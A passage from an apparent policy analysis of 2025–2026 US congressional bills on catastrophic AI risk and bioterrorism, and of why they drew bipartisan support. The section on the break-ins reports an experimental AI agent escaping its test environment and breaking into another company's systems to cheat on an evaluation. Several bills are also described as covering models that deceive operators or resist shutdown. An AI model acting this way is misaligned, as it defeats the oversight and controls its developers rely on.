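According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the three state laws amounted to "essentially a national framework" by July 2026. A company that publishes a safety plan for California has in effect published it for everyone. But Democrats governed all three states, and Utah's Republican-led legislature let a similar bill die after a unanimous committee vote.

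## Attempts in Congress at binding rules, 2025–2026

By July 2026 three states had given the country something close to national rules, but only Congress could order a federal agency to test models for biological risk or let one stop a release. Several groups of Republicans and Democrats tried to pass such rules in 2025 and 2026. In the Senate, a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put weapons, loss of control, civil liberties and jobs into a single testing programme. A year later Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated over catastrophic threats alone. If a narrow focus on mass-casualty weapons brings the parties together, the negotiation should have got much further than the broad bill. Neither had produced a law by early December 2026.

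### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on 29 September 2025, nine months after Romney's. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in both Biden's order and Romney's bill. All developers of such models would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds.

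A developer that failed to do this could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Romney's bill would have capped the fine at $1 million a day, but it would also have allowed prison sentences for anyone who knowingly released a banned model.

The Energy Department is a sensible choice for the job because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already employs scientists with security clearances. The bill also calls for classified testing, which would keep dangerous biological details secret.

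The testers would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition covers loss of control, deception of a model's operators, threats to critical infrastructure, and "weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government. It also covers a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

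The bill never mentions biology. Testers could treat a model's help with a pathogen as a weaponization risk, but the wording fits hostile states and organised groups better than a lone attacker. Only groups designated by the State Department count as foreign terrorist organisations. An American who wanted to release a virus for private reasons would be covered only if officials considered him "another adversary" of the government. Romney's bill addressed what anyone could do with a model, so this bill, though broader overall, may cover less bioterrorism than his.

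### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require companies to submit their models for testing. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. Unlike Romney's bill, this one would not let the government ban a model because of the results, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that the testers thought dangerous. The bill's large minimum fine is for refusing to cooperate.

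The bill describes the programme as a way of gathering evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and certification, and then update it every year. It would also have to propose ways to manage artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", if such a system seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

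The best argument for the bill is that Congress currently has to rely on what companies choose to show it. When Amodei testified in 2023, senators had to take most of his biological findings on trust, and CAISI still tests models only with their developers' consent. Compulsory access would let the government check such claims before deciding whether stricter rules are needed.

There is also a case for testing for several dangers at once. MIRI had complained that Romney's framework covered only misuse and so would miss a system that acted against its own developers. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition includes systems that hide their abilities or resist being shut down. Developers would also have to take part once they take steps towards a training run, so the department could ask for information well before release.

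Testing for harm to civil liberties and jobs is harder to defend. Any damage a model does to the labour market depends mostly on how employers use it after its release, which no laboratory test can settle in advance. The bill also joins civil liberties, competition and labour markets with "and", so a company could argue that an incident has to damage all three.

Companies could also object that every extra copy of their weights gives spies another chance to steal them. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made a more general complaint in March 2026. He warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He was commenting on a White House proposal for national AI legislation, but a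 bill that puts anthrax and unemployment into one definition is clearly open to the same criticism.

The clause on jobs could appeal to Republicans as well as Democrats. Hawley, the bill's lead sponsor, had listed workers among his priorities at the 2023 hearing. The bill's breadth may also be part of its attraction for a Republican who distrusts technology companies. Still, Blumenthal was the only cosponsor when Hawley introduced it.

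The two sponsors pushed for a vote in September 2026. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Hawley had by then opened an investigation into OpenAI because its AI had hacked another company. On 30 September he said that Congress should act "rather than sit back and spectate", according to the Axios newsletter *GOP's lost week* (Nichols, 2026). But the bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, was negotiating over a different bill.

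### The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks

Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. Thune and Klobuchar also kept to the gravest dangers in their public statements. Thune told reporters on 14 September that Congress could "put guardrails" around the more consequential threats without weakening the United States in the AI race. Klobuchar said she wanted government oversight of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", and that developers should have to work with government experts to verify and test them. Neither statement, as reported in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), mentions bias, misinformation or jobs.

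The bill's proposed requirements are much less certain, because nearly all the details come from anonymous sources. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, under a duty of care, and could send government auditors to test their products. Another lobbyist and a Senate aide said the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Reuters had also reported that negotiators were considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block an unsafe model, and that the company could challenge the decision there.

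A duty of care usually works through lawsuits after someone has been hurt. The reported version would suit the risk of bioterrorism better, because the secretary could ask for proof before anything had gone wrong. Its strength would depend on the definition of "reasonable", which Reuters could not get anyone to provide. The largest developers could say they were already taking reasonable steps if these meant testing a model on dangerous biology and training it to refuse some requests. Some companies would have to change their whole business if the steps included never releasing a capable model for download.

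Involving the courts might reassure Republicans who fear that officials would use power over AI models to control speech, since a judge could overrule those officials. In a biological case, though, the judge would have to weigh secret evidence about pathogens, probably in a hurry.

The federal bill would have overridden mainly the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Its limitation to catastrophic risk may have made the override easier for Democrats to consider, because state laws on discrimination and children's safety could have survived. But Democrats would still have given up Illinois's mandatory audits in exchange for a federal duty that nobody had yet defined.

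### Why the talks stalled

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in the Semafor article *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators seemed close to a bill and might introduce it the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described a dispute over how far the legislation should go, although she still considered this bill the most likely to move that year. By 16 September, Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterms, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

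At the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Semafor that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and January. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz said he was frustrated by this. Klobuchar had said two weeks earlier that she was still working towards an agreement. Although Cruz wanted a bipartisan law, he also blocked a separate Democratic bill to create an AI Safety Board.

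Cruz in effect said that the two sides disagreed, but he did not say what about. Compulsory testing is one likely obstacle, because Klobuchar had publicly emphasized it and the reported dispute was about how far to go. The override of state laws is another. Either way, the argument seems to have been over how much power government should have and whether federal or state government should have it. Nobody is reported to have argued that biological weapons were the wrong subject.

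Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that in June many Democrats also preferred to leave AI legislation until after the election, when they might get more of the credit for it. Republicans hostile to the technology industry, including Hawley, were reluctant to give AI companies anything resembling a win, according to the same report. That reluctance would have made it harder to find votes for a bill that the industry liked, and OpenAI was the most supportive company when Gold and Wu (2026) looked at the Senate talks in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

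President Trump gave Republican senators another reason not to vote for binding rules. On 14 September he said that the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. He also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That remark was about AI takeover, and his own Action Plan had accepted the danger from engineered pathogens. But a Republican senator who voted for a law against either danger would be defying the president over a bill that Trump would probably veto.

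### Republicans who wanted a law and Republicans who didn't

Trump's voluntary accord with the AI companies, signed on 29 September, exposed the division among Republicans. Thune called it "a step in the right direction" but told Axios that the Senate was still discussing how to "codify some safety protections". He had said the previous week, "I do think that the threats are real," and had met Amodei the night before the signing.

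John Hoeven of North Dakota agreed that AI needed statutes and regulation like any other industry. John Kennedy of Louisiana suspected that the companies cared about profits as well as humanity, and said he trusted them "like a rest-stop bathroom". By contrast, Rick Scott of Florida thought that the companies ultimately had to do the right thing themselves. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin doubted that Congress would find the right solution and wanted to preserve competition instead, Nichols reported.

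House Speaker Mike Johnson stayed close to the president's position. He had said in mid-September that AI legislation could not be rushed. After attending the White House meeting on the accord, he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Even if the Senate negotiators had agreed on a text, they would still have had to get it through the House, whose Speaker was in no hurry.

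### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed House attempt began as a June 2026 draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have overridden state AI rules for three years. A safety group immediately complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

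Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier requirements on larger companies. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), these include a risk management plan, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" while giving developers clear rules.

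WLRN reports that the bill would enforce these duties by letting a new under secretary of commerce for AI security license private organisations to assess developers. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. The bill would give the government more power over a dangerous model than Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, and its lead sponsor was a Republican.

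In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what they buy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The override is therefore far narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, but it covers the main subjects of the three state laws on catastrophic risk.

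On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill that would let states keep laws that protected people more than the federal act did, and would override only weaker ones. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build other AI systems, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

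A federal floor would let Illinois keep its audits and let another state go further if Congress were slow to respond to a new danger. It would also remove much of companies' reason to want a federal law. Schruers argues that inconsistent requirements cost small businesses the most and that the aim should be a single standard for all 50 states. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied at the same event that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That might give companies nearly uniform rules without a ban on stronger state ones, though the rules would be stricter than many companies want.

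Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, was on the same panel on 1 December. He wanted states to keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online, but thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. An epidemic is a clear example of such a risk. Fiefia said he would reintroduce his own bill in the coming session, so he evidently does not intend to wait for Congress. His position suggests that the two sides of the argument over state powers could agree more easily on biological weapons than on most other AI harms.

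### What the break-ins changed

In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped its testing environment. It broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) cites both companies' incidents as reasons for Congress to act.

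The incidents gave legislators a real event to cite, which the bioterrorism argument still lacked. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told AP that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". The anthrax letters were such a moment in 2001. The break-ins were a much milder one, as nobody died, but they made it easier to believe that AI could act against its developers' wishes.

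Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

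The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes events during structured testing, but the breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. To be covered, a system must also have cost over $100 million to train and have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exempt a new model for months after its release.

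A shutdown order would be of limited use against bioterrorism. It could stop other people from using a model after investigators had connected it to an attack, but the attacker would already have the instructions, and the order could not reach downloaded copies. Testing models before release is better suited to the threat of biological weapons, while a shutdown order matters more when the danger comes from the system itself rather than from a person using it.

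Other proposals that autumn had a similar emphasis. On 9 September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to develop ways to find and control AI agents. On 24 September members of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, wrote to Trump as he was meeting Xi. They asked for cooperation with China on testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for anyone who used AI to attack American infrastructure. The caucus's summary of the letter does not mention pathogens.

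Bills continued to cover biological weapons. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. A company could normally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

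This proposal is the closest successor to Romney's bill, with a shorter review and a different agency. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on such testers. Gottheimer's argument has merit for biology, because an auditor without access to secret information about weapons may not recognise a dangerous answer.

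| Proposal | Leading sponsors | Dangers | Government's power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Weaponization, loss of control, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition, jobs | Compulsory testing, but no ban based on the results |
| Senate talks | Cruz (R), Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Biological and nuclear threats, in Cruz's description | Audits, and blocking a release with a role for the courts, according to unnamed sources |
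| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Catastrophic risk | Suspension of development if catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Serious incidents involving powerful systems | Order to slow or shut down a system |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Review before release, normally with binding recommendations |

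In 2024 Romney's group excluded loss of control from its compulsory tests. Two years later Republicans were sponsoring bills about it, so agreement between the parties on AI safety no longer depended on the threat of people misusing AI. The break-ins do not fully explain this change, since Hawley had included loss of control in his bill ten months before them, and the draft behind the FRONTIER Act predated the breach by a month.

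### The Democratic majority

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. From January they would run the committees and decide which bills reached the floor. But ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans even for a measure Trump accepted. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House, assuming every member voted and every Democrat was in favour.

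The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus gives some idea of how many Republicans might be interested. Moran launched it on 19 November with two Democrats, Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members, which makes eight of 29 with the three chairmen included. Three of the eight represent Utah, where the White House had opposed Fiefia's bill earlier in the year. Obernolte and Trahan both joined, despite disagreeing over the FRONTIER Act. Zoe Lofgren also joined, though she had once criticized California's SB 1047 for concentrating on hypothetical catastrophes.

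The caucus plans to write and endorse bills, and to bring in developers and experts to brief members after an AI incident. Its announcement warns of catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security, but does not name biological weapons. Joining carries very little political risk for a Republican, because a caucus cannot regulate anyone and its members have not promised to vote for any particular bill.

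Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, wanted a broader bill. *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV, quotes his spokeswoman as promising "comprehensive legislation" on the risks to national security, workers and consumers. Democrats will therefore have to choose between a narrow bill that Cruz might support and a broad one that does more of what they want. Hawley's bill shows that a broad bill can attract some Republican support, but Democrats would need many more Republicans than one.

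Outside groups wanted more than the Senate negotiators had agreed on. The Leadership Now Project, an organisation of business leaders, called for compulsory incident reporting, government authority to stop the release of catastrophically risky models, and rules on who is liable for harm. Lau and colleagues reported that the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, wanted Democrats to hold hearings with technology executives and pass laws on AI, social media and data centres.

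Democrats also had to decide which committee would write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported a joint committee of both chambers. Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Some incoming House committee leaders, seeking to protect their own authority, were lobbying against a select panel. A dedicated committee might produce one coherent bill, but arguments over who should sit on it could take up the first months of the new Congress.

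### The lame-duck session

Any bill that had not passed by 3 January 2027 would have to start again. Obernolte still hoped to get his summer legislation through the House before then, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US are trying to lock in weak AI regulation", 2026). The article describes a bill that would establish CAISI by law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. That money would probably do more for biological testing than many of the new duties, because the tests need people to run them.

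Both sides had found terms they could accept while Republicans were in charge. After the election, waiting was risky for Obernolte, because Democrats could pass a version with the state-law floor once they controlled the House. Trahan therefore had less need to compromise in December than in July.

Lieu also wanted a vote before January, and called the Kill Switch Act a "common sense idea" that Congress could pass in the lame-duck session. House Democrats had just elected him caucus chairman, their fourth-ranking leadership post, so he would have more influence over the agenda if the bill failed. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu was also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, with its own federal floor.

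The Senate had little time. Nichols listed government funding, the annual defence bill, surveillance powers and the farm bill among the things senators had to finish before they left to campaign, and AI safeguards among those they might get to. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip controls to the defence bill. There was no sign of a similar push to add compulsory biological testing, or that Cruz and Klobuchar had published a text.

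## Which explanations of the bipartisan support fit the record

By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced many bills to guard against AI-assisted bioterrorism, most with sponsors from both parties, but Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to guard against it. A good explanation of the bipartisan support has to account for both the joint sponsorship and the lack of such a law. The table sets out five explanations that overlap but make different predictions.

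| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody defends mass death | The parties share a goal on biological weapons but not on bias or jobs |
| Terrorism suits Republicans and the security agencies | Republicans take the lead, especially when voters trust them on terrorism |
| Most measures cost little | Support shrinks as the duties grow |
| Sponsors left out contested subjects | Narrow bills do better than broad ones |
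| The parties disagree about remedies more than harms | The same danger unites or divides them, depending on the proposal |

### A goal that everyone shares

The idea of a valence issue, on which voters are all on the same side, comes from the political scientist Donald Stokes. In *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), he criticized the common picture of parties competing for voters along a single line from left to right, which valence issues do not fit. Egan, in *Partisan Priorities*, calls similar questions "consensus issues" and sets stricter conditions for them. Americans of all political views must share the goal, hold the federal government responsible for it and support spending money on it. He counts national security and health care as consensus issues, but not abortion or guns.

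Preventing a biological attack is probably a goal that voters in both parties share. In Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* (2026), a February poll, 83% of Americans called preventing international terrorism a very important foreign policy goal, and 80% said the same of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Both goals had broad support in each party, though the poll did not cover AI or attackers inside the United States.

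Politicians' behaviour also fits this explanation. Trump repealed Biden's order but kept voluntary tests for biological weapons, whereas the two presidents wanted nearly opposite things on bias.

Jobs do not fit the valence explanation, because most Republicans and most Democrats want the government to protect workers, and that goal is about as widely shared as stopping terrorists. The explanation is also little help in predicting whether a bill will pass. Egan found that Americans often don't much like a party's policies even on the consensus issues where they trust it most, so voters can share a goal without supporting any particular law to achieve it.

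If AI safety were an ordinary valence issue, we would also expect the parties to compete for credit. Neither had earned much credit by the summer of 2026. In a July survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 23% of adults said they agreed more with Republicans on AI policy, 22% with Democrats and 51% with neither. On every other subject in the survey, no more than about a third said neither.

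### Party reputations and national security

Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, argued that candidates emphasize the problems their party has a reputation for handling well. Political scientists say the party "owns" these issues. Petrocik tested his argument on presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports and voters' accounts of what worried them. According to Egan, Republicans own national security, crime and taxes, while Democrats own health care, education and the environment.

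One explanation is that Republicans supported safeguards against AI-assisted bioterrorism because terrorism was an issue associated with their party. But their reputation on terrorism weakened while their proposals for safeguards grew more ambitious. Gallup's *Neither Party Dominates in Favorability or Trust* (2025) put Republicans 22 points ahead in 2023 as the party better able to protect the country from terrorism and military threats, but only seven points ahead in September 2025. An August 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, which asked a slightly different question, found the parties nearly level, with Democrats at 37% and Republicans at 36%, according to WTOP News' *Trump ha desperdiciado las ventajas habituales de los republicanos* (2026) ("Trump has squandered the Republicans' usual advantages"). YouGov's *Republicans are less worried about terrorism than they used to be* (2026) reported that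 Republicans had also become less alarmed about terrorism by then.

Yet in 2023, when the Republican lead was large, Budd and Crenshaw sponsored bills that ordered only studies and plans. In 2026 Cotton, Obernolte and Lawler sponsored binding rules. This timing isn't what the explanation would lead us to expect, but it doesn't rule the explanation out. A party that is losing its reputation for security may work harder to restore it, and Egan finds that issue ownership usually changes very slowly.

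Issue ownership also gives Democrats little reason to raise the subject, although Markey, Blumenthal and Klobuchar all did. They may have done so because a pandemic is a health problem as well as a security threat. Markey's first bills gave the work to the health department, whereas Romney spoke of terrorists and adversaries. Each party could therefore treat biological risk as one of its own issues, which would be harder with a bomb plot. This is a guess, but it explains the joint sponsorship better than Republican ownership alone.

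Another theory concerns how politicians turn a problem into a matter of survival, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called "securitization" in their 1998 book *Security*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, someone in authority declares that a threat endangers the existence of something valuable, such as a state. This declaration is only a "securitizing move" unless the relevant audience accepts it, in which case the government can justify emergency measures outside the normal rules.

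Amodei's testimony and Romney's framework were moves of this kind, but Congress did not accept emergency measures and sent the bills to committee, where most of them stayed. The nearest thing to one was Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their models, and Trump cancelled that on his first day. Trump's administration went further when it pressed Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, but the reason was hacking linked to China.

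The theory fits the choice of agencies better. Recent bills would have the Energy Department or the National Security Agency test AI models, and would give Homeland Security the power to shut models down. But these agencies' security clearances are a practical reason to choose them, whether or not anyone believes that survival is at stake.

### What the measures would have cost

Much of the record fits the idea that politicians in both parties found it easy to give their support because they had little at stake. The House passed a bill on voluntary standards for DNA screening, while the bills to make screening compulsory stayed in committee. Trump kept voluntary testing of AI models and dropped compulsory reporting. Members of Congress could join the new AI safety caucus without promising to vote for anything.

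Low cost does not explain every case. The Risk Assessment Act of 2023 would have cost almost nothing, yet neither chamber voted on it. Measures that impose costs on companies have also won support from both parties. Illinois required annual audits of AI developers with most Republicans in favour, and leaders of both parties in Congress agreed to tighten chip controls that would cost Nvidia a great deal of money.

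Nvidia's experience is also evidence against the simpler explanation that companies block whatever they dislike. Republican leaders were ready to overrule the company a year after it had defeated similar controls, which suggests that these leaders will accept high costs for an industry when they think China would otherwise benefit. They had not shown the same willingness over biological weapons.

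### Subjects the sponsors left out

Romney's group left bias, disinformation and jobs to other bills, and S. 3741 does not mention AI. Biden's order included such contested subjects alongside biological policy, and Trump repealed the whole order but kept some of the biological policy. This contrast is the best evidence that leaving out contested subjects helps win bipartisan support.

Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar distinction within Trump's AI Action Plan. It saw much of the plan, including the biological and chemical tests, as part of an emerging consensus between the parties. But it expected trouble over the rule that federal agencies buy only "objective" language models, which could alienate Democrats worried about bias and misinformation.

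If the parties agreed mainly because of what the bills left out, narrow bills should have attracted clearly more support than broad ones. The difference in Congress is small. Hawley's broad bill and the much narrower S. 3741 each began with one Republican and one Democrat. The FRONTIER Act, which is limited to catastrophic risk, did better, with 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, up from five in July, according to Crowell & Moring. But Cruz and Klobuchar limited their talks to catastrophic threats and still could not agree on how far the government's powers should go.

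A narrow text can also put off Democrats such as Lofgren, who objected to California's SB 1047 partly because it neglected present harms.

### The same harm with different remedies

Two of Senator Mark Warner's proposals on jobs are unusually easy to compare, because they concern the same harm but only one requires somebody to pay. In July 2026 the Virginia Democrat proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund, which would use revenue connected with AI data centres to fund retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff. Crowell & Moring names no Republican partner for it. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, did work with Warner on the Economy of the Future Commission Act, which would look for ways Congress could support workers as AI changes the job market.

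On proposals about biological weapons, too, Republicans and Democrats together supported studies, voluntary tests and technical standards, then struggled to agree on compulsory tests and on whether federal law should override the states. Local officials of both parties made similar predictions about AI's effects but disagreed about regulation, especially when it involved redistributing income.

This explanation needs two corrections. First, the parties sometimes disagree about the harm itself, most clearly over bias, where one party sees the other's remedy as an example of bias. Second, members of the same party often disagree about how to address catastrophic risk. Fiefia, a Republican, fought the White House over his Utah bill, and Democratic governors Newsom and Hochul rejected or weakened bills from their own party.

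With those corrections, disagreement over remedies explains more of the record than any other explanation in the table. It is closely related to cost, since the disputed remedies usually make someone pay or give someone else power. The shared goal mainly explains why opponents attacked the duties rather than the aim. Republican ownership of terrorism as a political issue explains the least.

### A law on sexual images

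Both parties also supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI. The act also gives social media companies and similar websites 48 hours to remove an image after a victim asks. Biological risk was therefore not unusual among AI harms in bringing the parties together, although the explanations above assume it was.

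The Senate passed the Take It Down Act unanimously in February 2025. The House passed it 409–2 on 28 April, and both no votes came from Republicans, according to CBS News' *House passes "Take it Down Act"*. Trump signed it on 19 May, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan Take It Down Act Becomes Law* (2025), and websites had a year to prepare for the removal rule.

This bill created an enforceable duty, which none of the federal bills on AI and biological weapons did. Twelve organizations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned the Senate that it could suppress lawful speech, and digital rights groups complained that it offered no protection against people who request removals in bad faith. These objections resemble Republican fears that officials would use AI safety rules for censorship, but the bill lost almost no votes over them.

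The act imposes duties on people who post images and the websites that host them, not on the companies that build AI models, so comparing it with Romney's bill would be unfair. S. 3741, the synthesis screening bill, is a closer match because it also regulates an industry other than AI development.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading senators | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Cotton (R), Klobuchar (D) |
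| Who has new duties | People who post images, and websites | DNA sellers |
| Companies in favour | Meta, Snapchat, TikTok | Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies |
| Victims who could speak for it | Yes | No |
| Progress | Law | Not enacted by early December 2026 |

Both bills dealt with something almost everyone condemns, and both had support from a senior Republican, the same Democrat, and companies they would regulate. So the shared goal and the cost to industry don't easily explain why only one became law, but the presence of victims might.

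### Why victims may have moved Congress

In October 2023, Elliston Berry, 14, and Francesca Mani, 15, each discovered that classmates had used AI to make fake nude images of them. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) describes how Berry's mother appealed to Snapchat and her daughter's school without success, then contacted Cruz, her senator. His office drafted the bill. Both girls testified at a hearing in Texas and spent hours talking to congressional staff and journalists.

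Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for the tendency to do more for a known person than for a statistic, though experiments have produced conflicting estimates of its strength. Berry and Mani could also have helped by making the problem easy to understand and the remedy easy to judge, because a senator could ask whether the bill would have got their pictures removed. Their case also let Cruz show that the existing system had failed, since the pictures came down only after he intervened.

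Supporters of biological safeguards have no such witness. They have to persuade legislators that an attack might happen, that AI would make it more likely, and that a particular test would prevent it. If the safeguard works, there is no attack, and nobody can prove the safeguard was needed. A politician with limited time will find it easier to take credit for helping a girl in her own state than for preventing an attack.

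The anthrax letters support this view. They had already harmed people when Congress created its enforceable register of pathogens in 2002. The danger in 2026 was also biological, but it had no victims.

Pressure from victims was not enough to pass the bill. Berry and Mani were already campaigning in 2024, when House Republican leaders failed to bring it to a vote, according to Deseret News (2025). That December, supporters tried to attach the bill to a spending deal, but the deal collapsed after Trump and Elon Musk urged Republicans to reject it.

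In 2025, Cruz became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Melania Trump, the first lady, campaigned for the bill. Cruz's spokesperson told Chow that the biggest challenge with many such bills was "trying to secure priority and floor time", and that Melania Trump's support made the House move quickly. Cruz's staff also worked to win over technology companies. Here too, the sponsors had left out a contested subject, Section 230, the law that shields the companies from lawsuits over what users post. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode said the companies accepted the bill partly for that reason.

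So the victims may have mattered mainly because they recruited powerful supporters. S. 3741 went to the same committee as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the committee's chairman had not written it and the first lady was not campaigning for it. It is also too early to call S. 3741 a failure, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act did not pass in its first Congress either.

Child safety has produced other large majorities. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act, sponsored by Blumenthal and Blackburn. The act would have given online platforms a duty of care towards children, a heavier obligation than removing a picture. The House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, so even a bill about harm to children can stall when it requires more of technology companies.

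The Senate also took up higher electricity costs, another present harm. On 9 November 2026, senators voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would protect households from the energy costs of data centres. The bill covers much besides AI, so some senators surely had other reasons to vote for it.

### Whether catastrophes crowd out other harms

Some critics think talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said the real danger was present and "already in the hands of a few companies", according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025).

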